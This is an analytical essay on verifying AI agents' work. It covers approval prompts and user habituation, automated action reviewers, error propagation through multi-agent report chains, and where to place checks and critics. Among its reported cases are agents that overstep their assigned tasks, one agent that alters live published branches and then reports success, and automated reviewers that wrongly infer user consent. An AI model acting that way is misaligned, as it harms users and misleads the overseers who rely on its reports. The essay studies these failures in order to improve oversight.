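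Approval prompts are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traced 105 of 290 reports of file problems partly to user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random where in the session to place the command, so the testers who got through many prompts may have been the faster clickers.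 The testers also had no projects of their own at risk.

Reviewers of finished code show a similar decline. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written changes. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

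Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because people also approve doubtful actions in short sessions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven. In another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and asked the user about the other ten, including all seven excessive ones. This group had far fewer prompts to read but still blocked only 53.9 per cent of the excessive actions.

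A third group set standing rules in advance and blocked about 40 per cent of the excessive actions. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and usually said yes when asked. But some of the excessive actions were probably welcome. In each group, at least 84 per cent of the people who were asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which is unlikely to do much harm.

### Automated approval

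Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. It first makes a fast model judgement on every action that reaches it, then a slower one, with written reasoning, on any action the first flags.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

At these rates, a run with 500 harmless calls would have about 42 needless blocks with the fast stage alone and two with both stages. Using both stages also misses more dangerous calls, though the 17 per cent miss rate comes from only 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of a shared project.

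OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. It examines only actions that would leave the sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer approves 99.1 per cent of these requests and catches 90.3 per cent of artificial cases in which an agent oversteps its instructions. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review, the reviewer refused seven, and the agent had to stop and ask the user only three times. Both companies tested their own products on their own data, so the figures don't show which reviewer is better.

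A capable model isn't necessarily a good reviewer. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to judge each action of a customer-service agent before it ran. GPT-4.1 rejected about two thirds of the correct actions, and the agent's average success rate fell from 31.7 to 22.8 per cent as it kept revising correct work. Two much smaller models trained for the job rejected 15 to 18 per cent of correct actions. They left average success almost unchanged, but the share of tasks that the agent solved in all four attempts rose from 11.5 per cent to 15.9 per cent with one model and 19.5 per cent with the other.

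Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions when it makes important changes to live systems, where a mistake could delete a database. Its automated reviewer also skips file reads and edits inside the project folder, and OpenAI's skips everything inside the sandbox. These exemptions save time and make sense for a reviewer that looks for damage, but they mean neither reviewer checks whether the agent misread a spreadsheet cell.

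## What is lost if checking waits until results are combined?

If a misread number passes every check at the tool call, later results come to depend on it. By the time the results are combined, a checker may no longer see where each number came from, and fewer steps remain to correct it. How much this matters depends on whether the checker still has the original sources and whether the agent can act on the verdict. Waiting does let the checker catch errors that arise only when the agent combines its results.

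### A wrong cost figure passes through four agents

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed false figures through a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. The Researcher copied figures from company filings. The Analyst calculated changes and ratios from the Researcher's text alone. The Writer turned the analysis into 300 to 500 words of prose, and the Reviewer checked that prose for internal consistency without seeing any filing.

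In the paper's example, the Researcher's notes give Boeing's cost of goods sold as 71.2 billion dollars, when the true figure is 63.1 billion. The Analyst uses the wrong number to calculate an 8.3 per cent rise over the previous year. The Writer then reports that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The Reviewer approves the text because the figures and the explanation agree.

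At the start, anyone with the filing could have found the error by comparing two numbers. To check the 8.3 per cent, they would need the costs for both years. The supply-chain explanation is harder still to check, since it is a plausible reason for a cost increase that the filing may not show.

Singh and Pawar's experiments used 140 questions about real filings from FinanceBench, a set of financial questions with known answers. A program inserted 346 false figures, two or three per question, changing amounts by 15 to 40 per cent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. It did this just after the Researcher finished, so every false figure entered the chain at the first handoff.

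### Detection at each stage

Two checkers then looked for the false figures in each agent's output. GPT-4o had no sources, so it could only judge whether a figure looked suspicious. The other checker, a simple program, compared figures with the known answers, the evidence from the filings and the Researcher's text from before the tampering.

| Output checked | GPT-4o without sources | Program with reference figures | At least one of them |
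|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21.1 points along the chain, and more than half of that fall came at the first handoff. Better models start with higher detection rates. Working from the Researcher's output without sources, Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0 per cent of the false figures and Llama 3 70B found 51.4 per cent. False dollar amounts were harder to spot than false percentages, because a large company's costs could easily be 20 per cent higher than they are. However, a model that flagged every number would score 100 per cent, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for these models.

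Part of the decline is harmless, because later agents left some of the false figures out of their text. Every rate in the table is a share of all 346 false figures, so an omitted figure counts as undetected. In a later experiment, which ran the same chain without checks on a different model, 92.2 per cent of the false figures were still in the Analyst's output, but only 65.9 per cent were in the Writer's and 60.7 per cent in the Reviewer's. The program's detection rates for the Writer and Reviewer are close to these percentages, so it may have missed few of the false figures that remained.

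Leaving out a number doesn't always remove the error. If the Writer drops the 71.2 billion but keeps the 8.3 per cent rise, readers still get a false conclusion. The study measured survival by matching the inserted numbers, so that report would apparently count as error-free.

### Was the end check too late, or just powerless?

The later experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents and compared three arrangements.

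| | No check | Check at the end | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without false figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The arrangements Singh and Pawar compared differed in what happened after a failed check, as well as in where the check was placed. They describe placement as the only variable and conclude that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify". At each handoff, the check marked the false figures and included an instruction for the next agent to correct them. The check at the end recorded false figures but couldn't remove them from the report, so the 2.3-point difference between the first two columns must be variation between runs.

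The consistency scores vary in the same way. Reports with an end check scored 0.28 points higher than unchecked ones, although the check had changed nothing. Singh and Pawar compare reports with handoff checks against that higher score, which gives a drop of 0.51. Compared with unchecked reports, the drop is 0.23, which is smaller than the 0.28 difference that arose by chance.

The study didn't include a fair test of timing, which would send a failed report back for correction using the same reference figures. In the first experiment, the program still found 67.1 per cent of the false figures in the Reviewer's output, so an end check able to correct them could have removed a large share. It would probably still do somewhat worse than early checks, because the agent would have to find and rewrite every sentence that relied on a wrong figure.

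The reference figures also make the handoff checks look better than most real checks would. A developer who already had the correct figures could give them to the Researcher. Without them, a checker has to find the right table in the filing and may misread it just as the Researcher did. The position of the errors also favored the handoff checks, because the study inserted all of them immediately before the first check and none at the Analyst or the Writer. Decisive errors in real runs tend to come early, but not always before the first handoff.

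### Why the escape rates can't be multiplied

Singh and Pawar summarise their results in a formula. If a share $s_k$ of errors escapes the check at handoff $k$, they predict that the share surviving a chain of $n$ agents is

$$P(\text{survival}) = s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_{n-1}$$

The three checks flagged 75.4, 51.7 and 10.7 per cent of the false figures, so by the formula all three would miss 10.6 per cent of them (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893).

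This multiplication is valid only if each rate is measured on only the errors that all earlier checks missed. Here each rate is measured on all 346 errors, including those that an earlier check had flagged. Together the checks flagged 266 of the 346 errors and missed 80, or 23.1 per cent, which is more than twice the prediction. The check at the first handoff flagged 261 errors, and the other two checks found only five of the 85 that it missed. If the misses had been independent, those two checks would have found about 48.

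This is probably because the same matching program ran all three checks. A figure it couldn't match because of rounding or a different unit often failed to match at the next handoff too. The final survival rate of 16.2 per cent is lower than 23.1 per cent because the agents dropped some of the unflagged figures on their own.

Most of the false figures had already disappeared by the last handoff, but the paper also treats the low rate there as evidence that errors become nearly impossible to recover once they are in a written report.

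| Output checked | False figures still in the text | Flagged, of all 346 | Flagged, of those still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | about 78% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | about 74% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | about 43% |

The last column is the third divided by the second, assuming every flagged figure was still in the text. By this estimate, prose makes false figures harder to match, but checking the Writer's output still finds more than 40% of them.

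The first check flagged three quarters of the false figures, yet 70.2 per cent were still in the Analyst's output, so the Analyst must often have kept numbers that the check had marked as wrong. Many of these disappeared only after the second check marked them again, so that check may have been useful even though it found almost nothing new. Singh and Pawar didn't run the chain with the first check alone, so we can't tell from their results how much the second one contributed.

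### Sherlock checks the last step first

*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives almost the opposite advice. It describes a system that decides which steps of a workflow to check when the budget doesn't cover all of them. The system treats the workflow as a graph in which each node is a subtask and each edge carries one subtask's output to another.

To find out where errors do the most harm, the researchers used fault injection, which means breaking one part of a system on purpose and watching what happens. They ran a workflow normally and kept the result $y$. Then they introduced a fault at a single node $n$, reran everything after it and compared the new result $y'$ with the old one. In about half the cases the fault was a wrong output. In the rest it was an altered instruction or missing context from earlier steps. These proportions came from an earlier study of failures in multi-agent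 systems. The vulnerability of a node is the average damage $\Delta$ over these faults:

$$V(n) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{faults}}\left[\Delta(y, y')\right]$$

The tests produced over 15,000 recorded runs across more than 100 workflows. Faults in the final node did the most damage, followed by faults in the first node, where a misunderstanding of the task can spread to the rest of the workflow. Faults in the middle did the least, because later nodes often corrected them. Among the middle nodes, those that combine many inputs were the most vulnerable.

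Sherlock's placement algorithm lists the final node, then the first node, then the others from most inputs to fewest, and checks as many from the top of the list as the budget allows. Suppose one agent plans a market study, three agents each research a country, another merges their findings, and a last one writes the report. With a budget for three checks, Sherlock would check the report, the plan and the merged findings.

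In the researchers' measurements, checking a step took up to 28.9 times as long as running it. Sherlock therefore lets the next steps start while a check is still running, a technique called speculative execution. If the check leaves the output essentially unchanged, the system keeps the work done in the meantime. Otherwise, it discards that work and reruns the later steps from the corrected output.

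If a check leaves the output unchanged with probability $m$, and the steps that run before it finishes use $C$ units of work, the expected waste is $(1-m)C$. When $m$ is 80 per cent and $C$ is ten, the expected waste is two units. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, running later steps before the check finished cut the average time to a fully checked result by 48.7 per cent. Like guardrails that run in parallel with an agent, this method suits only work that the system can throw away.

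Sherlock raised accuracy by 18.3 per cent on average, compared with the same workflows without checks. Placement accounts for only part of this gain. The workflows ran on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but one type of check used a model with 70 billion, which may have contributed. Ro and colleagues also compared placements directly, with the same budget and the same method of choosing checks, and Sherlock's order beat both random and evenly spaced placement. This comparison is a cleaner test of placement than the financial experiment. Its main weakness is that the models are small and date from 2024, and newer models may correct more of their own errors as they work.

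### Why the advice differs

Singh and Pawar inserted errors at the start of a chain and measured where a check could still find them. Ro and colleagues inserted errors at every node and measured how much they changed the result. A developer needs to know both, because the benefit of checking a node is roughly proportional to the product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{output is wrong}) \times P(\text{no later step repairs it}) \times P(\text{check finds and fixes it})$$

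The middle term is 1 for the final node because no step follows it, which is why Sherlock ranks that node first. Sherlock's fault injection doesn't measure the other two terms. The researchers choose which node to break, however rarely it fails in practice, and they don't measure how easily a check would detect the fault.

In the financial experiment, the last term was zero at the end of the chain because the check there couldn't fix anything. The agents also had little chance to repair errors themselves, because each saw only the previous agent's text, and nothing in that text showed that 71.2 should have been 63.1. Many of Sherlock's workflows solved mathematics or programming problems, where the task contains most of what a later step needs to redo the work. This probably explains why errors in the middle so often disappeared.

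A check at the end is therefore most useful when the checker has the sources and can send the work back. If the sources aren't passed along with the work, it is best to check each figure before the first handoff. The check can happen later if the harness attaches the relevant page of the filing to each number. Singh and Pawar mention such handoffs as an alternative to their checks but didn't test them. They also recommend a check wherever parallel branches merge. Their chain had no branches, but Sherlock's results for nodes with many inputs support the idea.

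### Errors that begin at synthesis

Research agents search the web and write long reports with citations, so they combine far more sources than the financial chain did. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source multi-agent research systems. They compared samples of each agent's output with that agent's inputs. They counted a sentence as a mistake if the inputs didn't support it or its citations were missing, incomplete or based on uncited material.

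Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9 to 14.9 per cent of the samples. In Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent that summarised all the documents from a search did so in 62.0 per cent. The agents ran on models of different strength, so the number of documents may not be the only reason for the gap.

The researchers then traced faulty sentences in the final reports back to the agents that introduced the errors. In AI-Q, 84.7 per cent of these errors started with the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. In the other two systems, the shares were 52.6 and 100 per cent. AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes in only 30.9 per cent of its sampled sentences, compared with 70.8 per cent for the agent that wrote the research notes. But as with the final node in Sherlock, there was no later agent to correct its mistakes. Checks at every handoff before the orchestrator would have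 missed most of the errors in AI-Q's reports.

Those errors were mostly less serious than the false costs in the Boeing example, since about 70 per cent were faults in the citations. The tracing method also makes the orchestrator look somewhat worse than it was, because it starts from the final report and stops at the first agent with a mistake. If one agent invents a fact and the orchestrator repeats it without a citation, the error counts as the orchestrator's.

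Hirsch and colleagues tried two small changes to AI-Q. Giving the orchestrator excerpts from the sources instead of research notes raised the share of claims supported by their citations from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent. An instruction to use only cited information worked about equally well. Both gains are uncertain because the test had 50 questions and standard errors of three to four points.

The typical errors at synthesis differ between systems. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to classify the errors in 100 runs from each of two research systems.

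| Error in the run | Open Deep Research (GPT-5) | Step Deep Research (Step-3.5-Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the retrieved evidence doesn't support | 25 | 80 |
| Ignored contradictions or reliance on one source | 10 | 23 |
| Drift away from the user's request | 51 | 7 |

A checker would have to compare the report with the evidence to find the unsupported claims, but could notice the drift by comparing the report with the original request alone. Ignored contradictions are the hardest to find afterwards because, as *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out, a final report contains no record of how the agent reconciled its sources. If the agent found two conflicting figures, the reader may see only one.

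Agents also leave much of their evidence unused. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested six research agents on 100 questions chosen to provoke errors. The agents used much less of what they found late in a run, even when their searches were returning more relevant material. They also favoured points that many passages repeated, ignoring 83.6 per cent of small groups of highly relevant passages and 74.4 per cent of large ones. A check at synthesis can look for such omissions, because by then the agent has gathered all its evidence.

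The same study gives some support for checking earlier. In the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57 per cent of the errors that led to further errors occurred in the first third of the run. However, at most 1.8 per cent of any agent's planned actions relied on an earlier false claim, so these errors seem to have affected what the agents wrote more than where they searched.

The best stage to check also depends on the task. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) sorts failed runs by the earliest stage at which recovery became impossible. It attributes about 78 per cent of failures on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find, to a poor choice of search direction. On GAIA, a broader set of assistant tasks, the figure is about 6 per cent, and failures are more concentrated at synthesis. *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (2026) traces low scores mainly to early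 retrieval failures, although its tasks are designed to test synthesis.

Some systems combine results by having several agents vote. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, warns that agents who share a wrong source may all repeat its error, so a large majority can reflect a single mistake. If five agents each err independently 20 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about 6 per cent of the time. If all five copy their answer from one page, and such pages are wrong 20 per cent of the time, the majority is also wrong 20 per cent of the time. Agents that copy the same page vote unanimously whether or not it is right, so a checker needs to know which sources each agent used.

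### Teams in which nobody tests the whole

Checking every part of a job can still leave the finished product untested. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents, a project manager and eight coders, to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below 1,000 dollars. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between the two targets.

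Programs built by a single agent caught more cases than those built by a team. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only about 1 and 5 with two less capable models.

Some versions added reviews at the handoffs, so a coder could finish a module only after a reviewer had approved it. These reviews did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. This may be because other modules were still unfinished at the time of review.

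Giving one coder responsibility for the safety of the combined program worked better. This safety lead could change any coder's files. Across all five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 26 percentage points higher than with the ordinary team, and 32 points higher when the manager also wrote a safety document before dividing up the work.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group neglect a problem because it could be someone else's job. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the combined program on real data, and less likely to try to fix it when they saw it missing patients. In a statistical analysis, these behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the difference between teams and single agents. In a second task, which involved a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, they accounted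 for only 16 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Neither figure proves that the behaviours caused the difference, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them at random. The study also tested only Claude models.

Adding the safety lead changed who checked, when they checked, and what they were allowed to repair, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing. But the ordinary team's workflow didn't assign any agent to run the combined program on patient records, and reviewing the modules more often would not have changed that.

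## Is it better to check during the work, at completion, or by separate review?

For coding agents, having a second model review the finished work has raised scores more than reminding the agent to check as it goes or sending it back to recheck at the end. That result is mostly about who should check. There is less evidence about when to check, though it leans towards checking early enough to leave time for repairs.

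Zhang and colleagues tested this directly with the 17 designs mentioned earlier. They ran seven coding models on 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, three times per task. Without any added check, the models succeeded in 55.1 per cent of attempts on Terminal-Bench and 70.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified.

The simplest designs tell the agent in the prompt to run its work when it is done and read the real output. Reminders give similar advice after edits, at most four times per run. A completion gate sends the agent back to work once, when it first sends a message without a tool call, which the harness treats as an attempt to stop. In independent review, a critic with a fresh context tests the finished work and returns a list of defects. The agent revises the work, and the harness accepts the revision without a second review.

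| What the harness adds | Terminal-Bench: gain in points | Terminal-Bench: cost | SWE-bench: gain in points | SWE-bench: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instruction | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during the work | 3.5 to 5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Completion gate that asks for a check | 0.7 to 4.8 | 1.13 (early recheck only) | −0.5 to 4.1 | 1.20 (early recheck only) |
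| Completion gate that rejects the work | 2.1 to 6.0 | 1.60–1.76 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Independent review | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

Each gain is an average over the seven models, and the ranges cover the different designs of each kind. Costs are multiples of the cost without added checks, and include the critic and any revisions.

Without reminders, agents seldom check their work as they go. Only 6 to 14 per cent of the turns in which they edited a file led to a recognisable check before the next edit or the end of the run. After one type of reminder to check, they did so within two turns 58 to 72 per cent of the time. Agents that received reminders also produced 14 to 25 per cent fewer output tokens on Terminal-Bench.

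The rejecting gates add many steps by telling agents that "An automated verification pass has determined this task is NOT complete", when no such pass has taken place. The harness sends this message whether the work is right or wrong. Agents then worked for a median of 12 to 19 more steps, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 6 after a gate that only asked them to look over their changes.

### The same message, sent earlier

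To isolate the effect of timing, Zhang and colleagues triggered two of the gate messages early without changing their wording. The recheck request described in the first section and the rejection message both did better on both benchmarks. The rejection message's average gain rose from 2.1 to 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and from 4.1 to 6.2 on SWE-bench.

Across two messages, two benchmarks and seven models, the early version scored higher in 20 of 28 comparisons, lower in seven and the same in one. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored higher with the early version in all four of its comparisons, and accounts for half of the improvement from early rejection on Terminal-Bench. Qwen3.7-Max scored lower with the early version in three of its four.

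The early trigger is an addition to the ordinary gate, however, so it changes less than its name suggests. If the agent hasn't stopped when 80 per cent of its time is gone, the harness sends the message then. Suppose the limit is one hour:

| The agent would first stop after | Ordinary gate | Gate with early trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | Message at 40 minutes | Message at 40 minutes |
| 55 minutes | Message at 55 minutes | Message at about 48 minutes |
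| More than an hour | No message | Message at about 48 minutes |

The last row matters a lot. On Terminal-Bench, 50 to 93 per cent of runs reached the ordinary versions of these gates, depending on the model and the message. Many of the others probably ran out of time while the agent was still working. Some of the improvement must come from checking runs that would otherwise have gone unchecked. The improvement is therefore a good reason to trigger a gate at a set time as well as when the agent decides to stop, but it is weaker evidence that the same check works better when it comes sooner.

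Timing made almost no difference in a rougher comparison. Three of the designs send the agent a system message at different times, in nearly the same words, asking it to run what it changed and read the output. The average gains on Terminal-Bench were 3.3 points when the message came at the start, 3.5 after edits and 4.5 at completion. On SWE-bench they were 3.9, 3.6 and 1.5. The designs aren't fully matched, because an agent may get the message after edits four times and the others only once.

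All these differences are small for the amount of data. Each model made about 90 attempts per design and benchmark, so one extra success raises its score by more than a point. If the attempts were independent and 60 per cent succeeded, chance alone would give the gap between two such sets a standard deviation of about seven points. Using the same tasks in both sets reduces this somewhat, and averaging over seven models brings it below three points. A gap of one or two points between averages in the first table is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The researchers also chose a mix of easy, intermediate and hard tasks, so the gains may not hold for either benchmark as a whole.

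The effect of checking also varies widely between models. On SWE-bench, MiniMax-M2.5 improved under all 17 designs, by 2.3 to 14.9 points. On Terminal-Bench, Kimi-K2.7-Code got worse under six of the eight completion gates.

### A recheck that helped and one that did damage

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to write a search pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an IP address. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern, tested it and declared the task done. After the harness sent the rejection message, the agent ran 26 more tests, all of which passed. It then tried a line in which the date came before the address, and the pattern found nothing. The agent had assumed that the address always comes first, though the task doesn't specify that order. It removed the assumption and passed the benchmark's tests. In a run without the gate, the same model passed 39 of its own tests but kept the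 assumption and failed the benchmark's.

The second task was to set up a server that publishes two branches of a project as web pages with prescribed text. After Kimi-K2.7-Code reported that it had finished and tested everything, the harness prompted it to run its work the way a real user would. The agent pushed test content to both branches, which changed the published pages, and left that content in place. It reported success again but failed the benchmark's tests. In the run without a gate, the agent restored the required text after its own tests and passed.

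Neither outcome depended much on when the request arrived. The first agent happened to try a revealing case, and the second tested on the product it was about to deliver. A recheck request should probably tell the agent to test on a copy or to restore the original afterwards, which the request in the study did not do.

### What a separate reviewer changes

The critic and an ordinary completion gate both run when the agent reports that it has finished. The critic's advantage must therefore come from using a different checker, as noted in the first section, or from giving the agent specific defects to fix, rather than from checking earlier. The critic differs from reminders in both the checker and the timing.

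Qwen3.7-Plus was the critic for every agent. It costs less per token than six of the seven agents' models, so the gains don't seem to require a stronger or more expensive reviewer. The critic was instructed to list the task's requirements and test each one by running the product. In another MiniMax run on the log task, it tried a line with the date first and found the same defect that the rejection message had led the agent to find. It was also instructed not to change the product and to write test files only in a temporary folder, so a critic that followed its instructions couldn't have damaged the web pages.

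Reviewing only at the end can leave too little time for repairs. In one task, GLM-5.2 had to write a function that runs jobs in parallel and lets them clean up when a user cancels them. The critic confirmed that the clean-up never finished, but the agent hit its 45-minute limit before completing the repair. An earlier review would have left more time. However, all four review designs in the study wait for the agent to finish, so the results can't show whether an earlier review would work better or only examine half-built code.

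The evidence for the critic is stronger on Terminal-Bench than on SWE-bench, where much of the gain comes from Kimi. Review raised Kimi's SWE-bench score by 13.8 to 20.7 points. Without Kimi, the average gains of the four review designs fall to between 1.9 and 4.8 points, compared with 6.7 for early rejection. Review may still be better value, because it costs almost nothing extra, while early rejection costs about 50% more than the baseline.

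One model also accounts for much of the critic's advantage on the visual tasks. Zhang and colleagues had agents build 18 games, animations and interactive pages with and without a check, and raters compared the versions without knowing which was which. Versions made with a critic won more comparisons than they lost, by 13 to 24 percentage points. The margin was under three points for early rechecking and slightly negative for instructions and reminders. Qwen3.8-Max's margins with a critic were 71 to 92 points, while the other six models averaged about 4 to 13 points, depending on the design.

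Giving the critic the agent's whole trajectory, instead of only the changed files, improved the results on Terminal-Bench, had mixed effects on SWE-bench, and made the results worse on the visual tasks. It also raised the critic's cost by 29 to 43 per cent on the coding tasks. A trajectory shows where the agent skipped a test, but it also contains the reasoning that led to the agent's mistakes.

Each additional round of review tends to improve results less. On Terminal-Bench, the average score was 62.7 per cent with one review, 65.6 with two successive rounds and 66.1 with four. When four critics separately reviewed the same version, the average was 65.8 per cent and each attempt cost 62 cents, compared with 77 cents for four successive rounds. Separate critics are cheaper because the agent receives all the objections at once and revises only once.

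### Choosing which steps to examine

A harness can also intervene before an action, by having the agent propose several next steps and a model choose among them. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) calls this verification, although it compares plans and doesn't inspect finished work. Its first experiment used MiniMax-M2.7 on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. At selected steps, the model generated five candidate actions and judged them itself. Another model sorted the steps into phases, including "closeout", when the agent claims that the problem is solved or wraps up.

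| Where candidates were compared | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every five steps | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| While exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| While writing the fix | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| While testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| At closeout | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |
| At every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |

Closeout scores highest at the lowest extra cost, and Zou and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of step matters more than the number of checks. The scores are too close to establish that. Closeout and every-five-steps differ by 1.6 points, or eight tasks out of 500. The score without comparisons averages three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and every other score comes from a single run. The costs also leave out the model that sorted the steps. The idea is still plausible, because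 an agent about to submit an untested fix has an obviously better alternative, running the tests, and a wrong decision to stop ends the run.

There is better evidence against checking every step. In repeated runs, comparing three candidates at each step solved 75.3 per cent of tasks at 3.35 times the cost, with no benefit from the extra spending. When the agent was told that a verifier would choose among its proposals and that it had to vary them, its score fell to about 70 per cent. A check during the work can do harm simply by interrupting it. Zou and colleagues found that this agent departed most from its usual way of working early in the run, as it moved from exploring the code to fixing it.

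In the final system, a small trained model with 4 billion parameters scores each proposed action. The system requests alternatives only if the score is low, which happened at about 3.4 per cent of steps. With MiniMax-M2.7, the share of solved tasks rose from 75.5 to 77.2 per cent at 1.09 times the cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it rose from 72.6 to 74.3 per cent at 1.13 times the cost. The DeepSeek result is more convincing because the researchers tuned the threshold for MiniMax on 202 of the test tasks but used a fixed threshold for DeepSeek. Both cost figures exclude the cost of running the small model.

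This approach accounts for how doubtful each step looks, unlike the regular intervals calculated earlier. If even a small model can recognise doubtful steps, a harness can concentrate its checks on them. The risk is that silent errors often look ordinary. The agent in the website run would probably have scored highly on every page it wrote into the wrong folder.

### A well-timed gate that tested the wrong thing

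A gate can run at the right moment and block anything that fails its test, yet still let every mistake through. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 created computer models of factories from short written descriptions. Before anyone uses a factory model, a gate in the paper's software builds it, runs it briefly, and rejects it if it produces an error or gets stuck.

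The agents made 243 attempts. A model counted as valid if its throughput, waiting times and similar results were close to those of the researchers' reference model. Of the attempts, 207 produced valid models, 30 produced models with silent errors, and six hit a token limit. The gate caught none of the silent errors. It was switched off for 27 attempts and blocked nothing in the other 216.

Half of the silent errors were the same mistake, made in a task where an operator serves two machines and takes breaks. The agents stopped the machines during the break but did not stop the operator, so if the operator had a part in progress, the software counted the break as working time. This showed the operator as busy 94 per cent of the time instead of 88. The model still ran without trouble, and the factory's output was correct.

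Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira then wrote eight checks of how a model behaves. One tests whether every item that enters the factory can be accounted for, and another tests whether anyone is working at a machine that has stopped. Together the checks flagged 16 of the 30 faulty models and 21 of the 207 valid ones, so more than half of the alarms were false.

Even that result overstates how well the checks work, because the researchers wrote them after seeing how the agents failed. The rule about stopped machines found all 15 operator errors by itself, without a false alarm, and the sixteenth detection was a coincidence. A fairer test used 45 defects that the researchers had planted in correct models. The gate rejected four of them, the behavioural checks caught 11, and comparison with a reference model caught 32.

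No behavioural check could reliably find errors caused by an agent misunderstanding the task. According to one description, demand "has doubled", and the starting model supplied with it already included the increase. In all nine attempts the agent doubled demand again. The models were consistent and ran without errors, but they described a factory with twice the intended demand. None of the agents asked what the sentence meant. Asking before the first step would have taken very little effort, whereas a check at completion needs a reference model or a reviewer who knows the intended meaning.

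A reference can also be wrong. In a larger test, agents rebuilt experts' published model of a welding workshop. Three independently written versions agreed with one another but ran about 6 per cent slower than the published model. The researchers traced the difference to an error in the published model, which reserved the wrong crane during one operation. After they corrected it, nine new models built by agents came within 0.4 per cent of its result.

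### Reviewing several finished attempts together

Disagreement between independent attempts can show a reviewer where to look, even when nobody has the right answer. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) builds a system on this idea. An agent attempts the same task ten times, and the same model then reviews all ten results with access to the original files but no answer key.

The first analysis covered ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at each of 434 tasks from banking, law and consulting. When all ten attempts agreed on a point, they were wrong 34 per cent of the time. When they disagreed, at least one was right in 74 per cent of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47 per cent. A majority vote would therefore miss many correct answers that the agent had already found, and could never correct an error that all ten attempts shared.

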